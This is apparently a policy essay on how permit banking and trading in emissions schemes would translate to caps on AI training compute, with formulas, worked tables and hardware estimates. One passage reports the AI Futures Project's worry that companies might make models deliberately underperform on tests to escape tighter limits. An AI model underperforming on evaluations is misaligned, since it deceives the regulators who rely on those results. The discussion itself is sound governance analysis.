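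When EPA designed the larger federal scheme in 1997, it considered limiting how many allowances a firm could save. It kept flow control instead, partly because banking rewards firms for cutting emissions early. An archived page on the scheme, *NOx Budget Trading Program/NOx SIP Call*, shows that firms could use 22% of their saved allowances at full value in the 2008 season. That implies a bank of about 45% of the budget, and 1,000 saved allowances would have covered 610 tons. So firms were still holding a large stock even though most of it was worth only half as much for immediate use. According to EPA, a new programme for summer nitrogen oxides effectively replaced the scheme from 2009.

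### Credits that expired in Southern California

Southern California went further and did not allow banking. Its Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, opened in 1994 for large sources of nitrogen and sulphur oxides around Los Angeles, which had some of the worst smog in the country. Each credit expired if it was not used within its twelve-month period. The regulator staggered the periods, so that some credits ran from January to December and others from July to June. Firms could trade between the two groups, which gave them a little flexibility over timing but did not let them build up a stock from year to year.

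In the early years the regulator issued considerably more credits than firms needed. The surplus expired each year, so it could not add to emissions later. Banking would have let firms use those credits during the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, when gas-fired power stations ran far more than anyone had planned. Instead, firms had to compete for a single year's credits. The average price of credits for 2000 rose roughly tenfold, to around $45,000 per ton of nitrogen oxides, and emissions still exceeded that year's allocation. In 2001 the regulator temporarily removed the large power producers from the general market and required them to install pollution controls.

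Supporters and opponents of banking can both cite this episode. A bank would have kept prices down and given power stations a legal way to keep running. It would also have let them emit more nitrogen oxides, with less reason to install controls, in a region where the air was already polluted. Expiry removed the stock of old permits, but it could not stop emissions from rising when demand for electricity rose and power stations had to meet it.

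### The Good Neighbor Plan

EPA's 2023 Good Neighbor Plan was meant to address both the bank and the daily peaks. According to *Air Transport Rules*, a legal tracker run by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the plan set limits on nitrogen oxides from power stations and industry in 23 states whose pollution drifts across their borders. For power stations, it continued an existing trading scheme and added a yearly cut to the bank.

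The rule set a target for the bank of 21% of the season's combined state budgets, falling to 10.5% from 2030. If the bank exceeded the target, EPA would cancel the same fraction of every firm's saved allowances to bring the total down to the target. With a combined budget of 300,000 and a bank of 94,500, the target would be 63,000, so a firm with 1,000 saved allowances would keep 667. Under the older flow control rule, its 1,000 allowances would have covered almost the same amount that season, 659 tons.

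The rules differ more if firms wait or the bank gets bigger. Under flow control, a firm lost nothing until it used its allowances, so it could hold them in the hope of a better ratio. Allowances cancelled under the 2023 plan would be gone for good. If the bank grew as large as the budget, flow control would let banked allowances cover emissions equal to 55% of the budget in one season, while the 2023 plan's trimming would limit this to 21%.

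The plan also set a daily emissions rate for large coal-fired units. Once a unit's emissions above that rate passed 50 tons in a season, it would have to surrender three allowances for each additional ton above the rate. The rule targeted operators who had installed pollution controls but found it cheaper to leave them off and use up allowances. It would have reduced emissions at peak times, but because the rate limited emissions per unit of fuel, a station with its controls running could still burn as much coal as it liked on a hot day.

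Neither rule has been properly tested. Both were due to start in 2024, but on 27 June, less than two months into the ozone season, the Supreme Court suspended the plan while the legal challenge continued. The Court objected that EPA had not explained whether its cost calculations would still hold if some states dropped out, an issue unrelated to banking. EPA had already suspended the plan's requirements in 12 states in 2023, in response to other court orders, and it suspended them in the remaining 11 in October 2024. Earlier rules for an older ozone standard still apply.

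A federal appeals court put the main case on hold in April 2025, after the Trump administration announced it would roll the plan back. In January 2026 EPA began the rollback by proposing to accept eight states' own plans (*Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport*, 2026), and said it intended to deal with the remaining states separately. EPA does not appear to have issued a final repeal by early December 2026, so the plan remains a federal regulation but is not in force anywhere.

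### From smog to trained models

Where harm depends on peaks, regulators have discounted saved permits, cancelled them or let them expire, within trading schemes that otherwise worked much like those for carbon dioxide. A growth cap on AI training that restricted saving would therefore have precedent in emissions trading. There is also an algebraic reason for such restrictions, because one-for-one exchange assumes something about how harm changes over time, and someone has to justify that assumption for each new thing a government wants to cap.

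Firms in the north-east held a very large bank of allowances for several years and never emitted above the budget, so their record gives less support to the fear that firms will spend their savings all at once. But their behaviour in the summers of 2000 to 2002 is weak evidence about what AI developers would do. A power station emits nitrogen oxides as a by-product of meeting demand, and its owner gains nothing from emitting more of them than a competitor does. An AI developer might save training allowances precisely in order to use them together.

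Smog is also easier to limit with a cap on a region's total emissions, because nitrogen oxides from many chimneys mix in the same air. A cap on total training compute would do much less to limit how capable the best model could be, since a developer could use its whole share to train one model.

Emissions and training differ most clearly in how long their effects last. Suppose the firms in the first table emit 50 tons one summer, 150 the next, and 50 the summer after that. By the third summer, the smog from the second has dispersed and the air is about as clean as it was in the first. If the numbers were the sizes of the largest models trained each year, the second year's model would still exist in the third. Its owner could keep running it unless somebody withdrew it, and withdrawal would achieve little once others had copies. A two-for-one ratio penalizes firms for one bad summer. A regulator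 who finds the ratio too lenient can change it before the next summer, but changing it for training allowances would not remove a larger model that had already been trained.

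## How saved training allowances add up to one larger model

If a growth cap gave each developer a yearly allowance of training compute, a developer that saved its allowances for three years could train a model about twice as large as the cap would otherwise permit. Buying other companies' allowances would multiply that figure. No published proposal appears to contain this calculation. It uses the growth rate and yearly ceilings from *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which Cleo Nardo posted in March 2023, and treats each year's ceiling as a quantity of FLOP that a developer owns and can use up.

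It also assumes that saved allowances never expire, that each one covers as many FLOP later as it would have at first, and that the developer can use them all in a single training run. Whether the developer would have enough chips for that run is a separate question.

### The pooling formula

Suppose the allowance grows by a factor g every year and this year's allowance is A. Last year's was A/g and the year before's was A/g². A developer that has saved everything for n years, counting this one, holds

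A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^(n−1))

Dividing by A gives R, the size of the pooled model as a multiple of the permitted path. The terms form a geometric series, so

R = (1 − g^−n) / (1 − g^−1)

With one year's allowance, R is 1 and the model is on the path. Each earlier year adds less, because its allowance was smaller, and R can never exceed g/(g − 1). At 0.2 OOM a year, g is 1.58 and this limit is 2.71. Saving for three years brings R to 75% of the limit, and saving for five years brings it to 90%. Saving for a century would produce a model only a third larger than saving for three years.

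Because the cap itself rises every year, it helps to know how long the permitted path would take to reach the same size:

lead in years = log R / log g

Few developers could stop training altogether for two years. If a developer saves a share s of each earlier allowance and trains smaller models with the rest, R falls to 1 + s(R − 1). If allowances grow by 0.2 OOM a year, a developer that saved half of its allowance for two years and added the savings to its full third-year allowance could train a model 1.51 times the permitted size, a lead of about eleven months.

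### Three years of saving at 0.2 OOM a year

In this example, the largest permitted model in year 0 has size 1. One developer owns a model of that size, trains nothing in years 1 and 2, and uses three allowances at once in year 3. It saves no allowances after that. Its rivals train up to the limit every year.

| Year | Allowance | Rivals' best model | Saver's best model | Step at the frontier (OOM) |
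|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 8.08 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 8.08 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.09 |

The three allowances add up to 8.08. A model that used all of them would be 2.03 times the size permitted in year 3, and about 1.5 years ahead of the path. Under Nardo's ceilings, where year 0 is 2022, this model would use 8.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. The ceiling would not reach that level until July 2026.

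The saver's best model grows by 0.91 OOM in one year, but 0.60 OOM of this is catching up. A cap without banking would also let a developer train nothing for two years and then train a model of 3.98, because the ceiling for year 3 doesn't depend on what the developer did earlier. Banking adds the other 0.31 OOM, and only that part takes the model above the path.

Frontier capability depends on the best model anyone has, so the rivals' progress matters too. The rivals kept to the path, so the frontier was already at 2.51 in year 2, and the pooled model moved it by 0.51 OOM in a year instead of 0.20. If the rivals had also trained nothing, the frontier would have moved by the full 0.91 OOM. A ban on banking would have reduced that step to 0.60 OOM, which is still three years of growth at once.

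The lead is temporary if only one developer saves. In year 4 nobody can train anything larger than the pooled model, and by year 5 ordinary models have overtaken it. Over the five years the frontier rises by one order of magnitude, as it would have without banking.

However, developers could keep the frontier permanently ahead of the regulator's path by taking turns. Suppose three of them each save for three years and use their savings in successive years. Each year, a different one then trains a model 2.03 times the permitted size. After the first jump, the frontier again grows by 0.20 OOM a year, but it stays about 1.5 years ahead of the regulator's path.

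### Why a tighter cap gives a longer lead

The lead depends heavily on the growth rate. The table compares a three-year pool with an unlimited one.

| Growth factor g | OOM a year | R, three years | R, unlimited | Lead in years, three-year pool | Lead in years, unlimited pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.58 | 0.20 | 2.03 | 2.71 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
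| 1.26 | 0.10 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 2.74 | 11.00 | 10.6 | 25 |

When allowances grow slowly, the old ones are nearly as large as the new one. Last year's allowance is a quarter of this year's at fourfold growth and 91% of it at 10% growth. The permitted path also takes longer to grow by the same factor, doubling every six months at fourfold growth but taking more than seven years to double at 10%. The second effect is much larger. Between the top and bottom rows, R for a three-year pool only about doubles, while the lead goes from ten weeks to more than a decade.

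A tighter cap still produces a smaller pooled model in absolute terms. If the cap is 1 in year 0, the next three years of allowances add up to 84 at fourfold annual growth and only 3.6 at 10%. That is less than the 3.98 that a cap growing 0.2 OOM a year would permit in year 3 without any banking. So a tight cap with banking can be stricter than a looser cap without it, at least for a few years. The long leads in the table measure how far ahead of the regulator's schedule a pooled model would arrive. A government that chose 10% growth presumably wanted the extra time, and one developer with three saved allowances could take away ten years of it.

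Under a flat cap, which issues the same allowance every year, R has no upper limit. Every term in the series is 1, so R equals n. Three years of saving allow a model three times the permitted size, and ten years allow one ten times the permitted size. Any saving gives a developer an infinite lead in years, because the permitted size never grows to match the pooled model.

If the cap falls, R grows faster still. When allowances shrink by 20% a year, three years of them add up to 3.8 times the latest one. Many carbon dioxide schemes have falling caps and let firms keep permits from earlier years, so emissions in a late year can be several times that year's cap. This does little harm to the climate, because warming depends on cumulative emissions. But a growth cap on AI is meant to limit how large the largest model can be at each point in time, and a developer can exceed that limit by spending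 several years of allowances on one model.

### Buying other companies' allowances

When a power station sells permits to a cement works, emissions move from one plant to the other and the total stays the same. Trade in training allowances would also leave total FLOP unchanged, but FLOP that would have trained two models could then train one larger model.

If m developers receive equal allowances and one buys all the others, it can train a model m times the permitted size in a single year without banking. Buying one rival's allowance doubles the permitted model size, about as much as three years of saving would. With five developers, one that bought the other four allowances could train a model five times the permitted size, which is 0.70 OOM above the path and 3.5 years ahead of it.

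The effects of banking and trade multiply. If all five had saved for three years before selling, the buyer's model would be 5 × 2.03, or 10.1, times the permitted size. That is 1.01 orders of magnitude above the path, which amounts to a five-year lead.

The multiplier is smaller when one developer already receives a large share of the allowances. A developer with 40% of them could make its model at most 2.5 times larger by buying the rest, or 5.1 times if everyone had saved for three years.

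A close rival would want a very high price for its allowances, because selling them would leave it behind. Companies with no plans to train a frontier model would be more willing to sell. Bornstein and Bedi propose a scheme for inference in which small companies would earn money by selling surplus allowances to large ones. The same provision in a scheme for training would give the largest developers a ready supply of allowances.

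In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes such a market for training. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and require developers to hold permits measured in compute. Christoph presents trade as an advantage because it would allocate "scarce frontier compute to the highest-value uses". But if the highest-value use is one very large model, trade will tend to combine the permits for that model. Christoph warns that developers might split their workloads to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run, but doesn't discuss the opposite problem of combining permits or include a rule on saving them.

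Christoph's permits are also weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with better safeguards would need fewer permits per FLOP. Combined with banking, this weighting would reward developers for waiting to use their permits. A developer could bank 8.08 permits while it needed one per unit of compute, then improve its safeguards until it needed only half a permit per unit. The banked permits would then cover a training run of 16.2 units. The model might well be safer than it would have been without the incentive, but it would also be twice as far above the original path.

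Developers might be able to accumulate allowances through their own subsidiaries instead of buying them from other companies. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that caps set for each company give developers a reason to split into several legal entities, so the regulator would have to count related entities as one. If every new subsidiary received its own transferable allowance, a developer could split up on paper and combine the allowances for one training run. Auctioning the allowances, or basing them on past use, would remove most of the gain from splitting, but developers could still buy allowances from other companies.

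### Three units for an allowance

So far an allowance has meant a yearly budget of FLOP. Such a budget can let a model exceed the permitted path even without banking, because it limits only the compute used in one year, while the model keeps the effect of all its earlier training. A developer could train a model with 1.58 units in year 1, then continue training it with 2.51 in year 2 and 3.98 in year 3. The model would then have 8.08 units of training, though the developer had never saved an allowance. The steps would be less abrupt than with banking, at no more than 0.41 OOM in any year, and compute added in stages may improve the model less than the same compute in one planned run. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* closes this loophole with its effective training footprint, which includes all of a model's earlier training.

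*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a budget for all research and development, which leaves even more room for a large run. It estimates that an ordinary final run uses about a tenth of the budget. Suppose a company saves a total of one fifth of a year's budget over years 1 and 2, then adds the savings to an ordinary final run in year 3. The run becomes about three times as large. Without banking, the company could get the same result by cutting its other research by nearly a quarter in year 3. Banking would let it spread those cuts over the two earlier years. The scheme therefore needs its backstop limit on single runs whether or not developers may save.

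A regulator could instead issue capability increments, each giving a developer the right to raise its best model's capability by a fixed step each year. If a step corresponds to 0.2 OOM of training compute, three saved steps come to 0.60 OOM and raise a model's training compute from 1 to 3.98, which is on the path. Savings under a compute budget exceed the path because the sizes are added directly (1.58 + 2.51 + 3.98), whereas increments add on a logarithmic scale. Banking increments would still concentrate growth in one jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better it is to have two years of progress spread over two years than to have none for two years and then the same progress in an instant. A developer that saved two increments would produce the second pattern, and whether that is more dangerous depends on what people could have learned from the intermediate models.

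Limiting increments in capability requires a good measure of capability, and the choice of measure affects what a developer can do while it saves allowances. A commenter on Nardo's essay suggested limiting the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of tests. Someone replied that it might be better to limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit. The commenter later added that the basket would also give developers a reason to branch out into kinds of problem it did not yet cover.

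The perplexity measure that Pachocki proposes would also work as a unit for allowances. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trend lines to OpenAI's published figures for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If a regulator had set the yearly increment at the older rate, three saved increments would permit a fall of 0.066. At the newer rate, OpenAI would achieve that fall in about five months, and a year's progress would use up about seven years of increments. Developers under such a cap would have little reason to save increments, because they would need each one as soon as it arrived.

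Progress that the measure misses would accumulate without using up increments. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer could keep its loss unchanged for three years, save three increments and spend the time improving its reinforcement learning. Its next model would be on the path as measured by loss, but its capabilities could be well above the path.

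The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests to avoid tighter limits. It thinks regulators could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and having automated auditors check the companies' research. If increments were bankable, a company that escaped detection would have a stronger model than the regulator knew of and would still hold increments it had already used.

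Some limits on capability do not grant increments. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under this proposal, as under Pachocki's limits, a developer would not accumulate any allowance by waiting.

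A run ceiling limits the compute used to train any single model and doesn't give developers an allowance to use up. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes such a ceiling, banning AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. Nardo's target is a run ceiling that rises on a timetable. Under either rule, developers who train below the ceiling get no credit for the compute they didn't use.

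Banking would return if the regulator let unused headroom carry over. Suppose a developer trained models at half the ceiling in years 1 and 2. It would have unused headroom of 0.79 and 1.26, which, added to the year 3 ceiling, would permit a model of 6.03, or 1.51 times the path. If it trained nothing in either year, it could again train a model of 8.08. Carry-over would also be too generous, because a company could earn credit without giving anything up. A start-up that could never have afforded a model at the ceiling would collect as much credit as a large laboratory that had held back. If start-ups could sell that credit, the supply would grow with the number of registered companies.

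The table shows the largest model each rule would permit in year 3, starting from a model of size 1. In the last column, one developer holds the rights that five equal developers have saved over three years.

| Unit of allowance | One developer | Rights of five developers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute budget | 8.08 | 40.4 |
| Capability increments of 0.2 OOM | 3.98 | 1,000 |
| Run ceiling, no carry-over | 3.98 | 3.98 |
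| Run ceiling with carry-over | 8.08 | 40.4 |

A developer's own banked capability increments never take it above the path, but increments are by far the worst unit to trade. If five developers hold three increments each and one of them buys the rest, it has fifteen. Fifteen steps of 0.2 OOM make 3 OOM, a factor of a thousand. The buyer could legally train a model about 250 times the size the path allows, twelve years ahead of schedule, even if it had no practical way to build one. A regulator that chose this unit would have to forbid transfers between companies and decide what happens to the increments when two companies merge.

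## Whether a saved allowance can be spent at once

An allowance gives a developer the right to train a larger model but does not supply the chips. After saving for three years under a cap that grows by 0.2 OOM a year, a developer may train a model about twice the permitted size. To do so, it has to use roughly twice as many chips or run the same chips for twice as long.

### What a very large run needs

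Developers train large models on many thousands of specialised chips that work as one machine. The chips exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections as well as electricity and cooling, and a run occupies them for weeks or months. The size of the run is

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × running time

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, 1,000 H100s running at 30% of that speed do a little over 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. At this rate, using up the three-year pool under Nardo's ceilings, 8.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, would take about 5,200 H100s for two months. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the largest in early 2026, would take about 640,000. A pooled model trained with twice that much compute would take 1.3 million,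 or about 430,000 if they ran for six months.

Power becomes a serious constraint at that scale. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 and its share of the supporting equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts, so 1.3 million of them would draw nearly 1.9 gigawatts, as much as all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Newer Nvidia chips could do the same work with about 1.1 gigawatts.

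The developer therefore faces a legal limit and a physical one, and the smaller of them decides the size of the jump:

largest run = min(allowances held, what the hardware can do)

If a developer has saved allowances for 8 units of training but has hardware for only 4, it can't spend the other half until it gets more chips. If it has hardware for 16, it can spend all 8 at once, and only its savings limit the run. A cap strict enough to matter makes the second case more likely, because it keeps training runs smaller than developers could otherwise manage and leaves them with spare hardware. Nardo's ceilings are an extreme example. Colossus, the data centre xAI built to train Grok 3, had over 100,000 H100s, about twenty times as many as the pooled run would have needed in 2025.

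### Where the chips would come from

Developers use the same fleet of chips to answer customers' queries, run experiments and train new models, including their largest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleet's size for five developers by converting their chips into H100s of equal computing power. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. One million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

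The estimate that final training runs take 10% of research compute came mainly from OpenAI's figures for 2024. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* adds similar evidence from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Excluding its video model, Hailuo, MiniMax used about 12% of its research compute for final runs, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. Including Hailuo would bring the share closer to 20%. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so a developer like OpenAI might use about 5% of its total yearly compute for final runs.

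Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic could therefore enlarge a training run several times over without taking chips away from customers.

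Anthropic has begun to publish a finer breakdown of its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, along with two measures of how far AI systems carry out AI research and how well people oversee them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it chose compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of research compute from 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI systems took about 12%. If a final run normally takes 10%, Anthropic could double it by borrowing slightly less compute than AI-driven research used that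 week. One week is weak evidence of the usual shares, though, and Anthropic expects them to change if developers agree to slow down.

Developers already move chips between uses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic schedules training around customers' peak hours. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript of an interview with the company's chief financial officer, describes flexibility as including the use of the same compute for model development, internal work and customers. But a developer that takes chips away from customers risks losing business to competitors. Axios also reported that when Anthropic capped customers' usage at peak times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

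Some chips are harder to reassign. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and cloud companies use part of it to offer the developers' models through their own services. Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control those chips and so may be unable to use them for research. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The rest of Anthropic's fleet is a mixture of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which would be difficult at best to combine in one run. The largest single block at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, with about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s or about two fifths of Anthropic's total. At the rate in Epoch AI's H100 example, the campus could do around 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months.

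A developer could also rent more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five leading developers at probably less than half. SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centres, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. But at short notice, cloud companies usually offer only hundreds or a few thousand chips. That would be enough for a training run under Nardo's ceilings, but far too few for a run at the frontier of 2026.

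### How much hardware a three-year bank would take

Suppose a developer's largest run in year 0 has size 1 and takes 5% of its compute that year. The developer trains no new models in years 1 and 2, then wants to use its whole bank in year 3. The table shows the share of its year 3 compute this would take at different rates of fleet growth. The last column assumes it has also bought the three-year savings of four equal rivals.

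| Yearly growth of the fleet | Run in year 3 at the usual 5% share | Share needed for its own bank (8.08) | Share needed for all five banks (40.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 40% | 202% |
| 1.58-fold | 4.0 | 10% | 51% |
| 2-fold | 8.0 | 5% | 25% |
| 2.5-fold | 15.6 | 3% | 13% |

If the fleet doubles every year, the developer can spend its own bank without taking compute from customers or experiments. If the fleet doesn't grow, spending the bank takes 40% of a year's compute, which is the whole fleet for nearly five months. That would be very expensive but not impossible. Hardware is an absolute barrier only in the top right-hand cell, where the developer could use no more than half of the allowances it had bought, because a rival that sells its allowances keeps its chips.

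Recent growth is close to the bottom row. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers have grown faster, at least in spending. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the growth in OpenAI's spending at about threefold a year.

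A developer that needs new hardware must order it well in advance. Epoch AI estimates that buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, possibly with its own power plant, takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. These are typical times, though xAI built Colossus in 122 days.

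Delays of this length would hold up a developer that suddenly received a large allowance. They matter less to one that has been saving, because it knows years ahead when it means to train and can order the data centre when it begins to save. It can earn money from the new chips by serving customers until the run starts.

### Moving everything to capabilities

The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for work on capabilities. A company that moved all its compute to capabilities would have twenty times as much for that work without buying more chips. That increase is 1.3 OOM, or six and a half years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

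The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which makes the effective increase closer to tenfold. A company that stopped serving customers would lose its revenue, so a partial shift is more plausible. Moving half of the compute that serves customers would raise the capabilities share from 5% to 40%, an eightfold increase.

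The minimum shares would forbid any of this while they were in force. If a government had both minimum shares and training allowances, a developer could still spend its banked allowances. Suppose a final run takes a tenth of the capabilities share, or 0.5% of the company's total compute. A three-year bank would allow a run about twice as large, which would take 1%. The company could free up the extra 0.5% by cutting its other capabilities work, and it would still meet every minimum.

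### Why a late run is stronger than an early one

While a developer saves its allowance, chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training. Both add to the overhang. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes what happens when a government lifts a limit on training: the same money buys a larger run, the run uses better methods, and higher expected returns attract more money. In this account, capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the limit, but probably do not catch up completely.

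According to the essay, a slowly rising cap is better than a pause partly because the rise relieves some of this pressure. A developer that banks its allowances gives up that advantage, because it pauses its own training and then releases several years of progress at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year and that every developer learns them. A run of 8.08 units in year 3 would then achieve as much as a run of 65 units in year 0. The rivals' runs benefit equally, so the saver's model is still 2.03 times the permitted size. But each FLOP saved from year 1 can now do what four could have done then, which gives the developer a strong reason to save. If the developer has also kept secret a method that cuts its compute needs by another third, its lead over the permitted model grows from about twofold to threefold. Nardo's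 effective training footprint would counter this by counting the more efficient methods as extra compute, provided the regulator found out about them.

The AI Futures Project distinguishes overhangs by what a rule leaves unused. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which developers agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Researchers would keep discovering better methods that nobody could use in a larger model, creating an algorithmic overhang. A company could very quickly return to nearly the original trend if the limit were relaxed or if the company broke it. Others could also steal the methods. Pachocki's limit would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because developers could keep improving their models after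 pre-training.

Moving compute from research to customers creates a compute overhang, because a company can move it back. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to about 20%. Reversing the cut would more than triple the compute for that research. A rule that delays the use of finished models creates a capability overhang. If companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research, they will always have better models that they can't yet use for it, and a company that ignored the rule could use those models without another training run.

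Training allowances would limit training runs but not research or chip purchases, so developers would still accumulate better methods and more hardware. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, criticises rules that only delay training runs. He expects "sudden bursts of progress" when regulators eventually approve the runs. A banked allowance resembles such an approval, except that the developer chooses the date.

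### Forethought's estimates for a broken deal

The largest published figures for an overhang come from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, the proposed American-Chinese agreement. Under the plan, software progress pauses around 2030 while the stock of compute keeps growing. The critique examines what would happen if the agreement collapsed and set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing rate.

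The estimate takes two inputs from the AI Futures Project. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster.

| | Start of 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute since 2030 | about 100-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| Speed of the explosion | 5² = 25 times faster | 5⁴, or about 600 times faster |
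| An explosion that would have lasted a year | about two weeks | less than a day |

These figures count only the extra compute. A country that broke the agreement could also use software techniques that the plan had banned, which would make the explosion even faster. By the late 2030s, more companies and countries would have enough compute to start one. But the fivefold rule is an estimate, and for 2040 Forethought applies it across four orders of magnitude. Within that range, AI research might run into delays that more chips can't shorten, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish. The 25-fold figure is less likely to be wrong for this reason than the 600-fold one.

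Banking would release much less. A three-year bank doubles the compute for one training run without adding chips. Even if it doubled all the compute available for research, by the same rule an explosion would be only about 1.6 times faster.

The smaller release would be lawful, however. In Plan A, the main protection against a large release is the threat of retaliation. Each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them if it detects a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would really destroy the other's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. Even if one would, a developer that spent banked allowances would not have violated anything, so the other country would have no grounds to retaliate.

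Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop hardware growth and let software improve slowly. Under that plan, a developer with a three-year bank would need 40% of its yearly compute to use its savings (the top row of the earlier hardware table). Forethought concedes that progress through hardware is probably safer in other respects, because large models can reason in text that people can read, and that new software leaks more easily than chips. It would still start with software, because governments could add hardware later but would find it very hard to destroy existing hardware.

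### Whether the time gained is worth the overhang

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite the overhang. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained by the delay. A limit may also stay in place, or regulators may lift it gradually, and in either case there is no sudden jump.

To see the source of the disagreement, suppose training runs would grow by 0.5 OOM a year without a cap. A cap holds growth to 0.2 OOM a year for three years. After it ends, training runs grow by 1 OOM a year until they reach the size they would have had without it.

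| Growth since the start | Reached without the cap | Reached with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOM | 3.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.4 OOM | 4.8 years | 4.8 years |

The cap delays the first level by 0.9 years and the second not at all, so the time between them falls from 1.8 years to 0.9. The cap helps if people can use the early delay to prepare, but if they can prepare only by studying models between the two levels, it halves the time they have. If catching up took longer, the cap would delay the second level too.

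This defence works for the cap but not for banking. When one developer saves and its rivals keep training up to the limit, the frontier advances on schedule. The saver's restraint doesn't slow it, so there is no benefit to offset the harm of the later jump. If every developer saved, the frontier would stand still for two years, and that delay would have to be weighed against the jump at the end.

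A long slowdown might also reduce the overhang by slowing the production of chips. Epoch AI argues that investors wait to see what each new generation of models earns before paying for the compute to build the next. A cap that delays better models would delay that evidence too. Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow even without a cap. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer construction times would delay it to about 2035.

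By Josh You's figures, new computing capacity was still doubling every nine months in November 2026, so there was little sign of such a slowdown. Existing models also bring in revenue, which can pay for chips while a cap limits the training of new ones. Under the AI Futures Project's split, 70% of compute would serve customers, and those chips could later train a model. A training cap would therefore slow chip production significantly only if customers lost interest in models that were no longer improving quickly.

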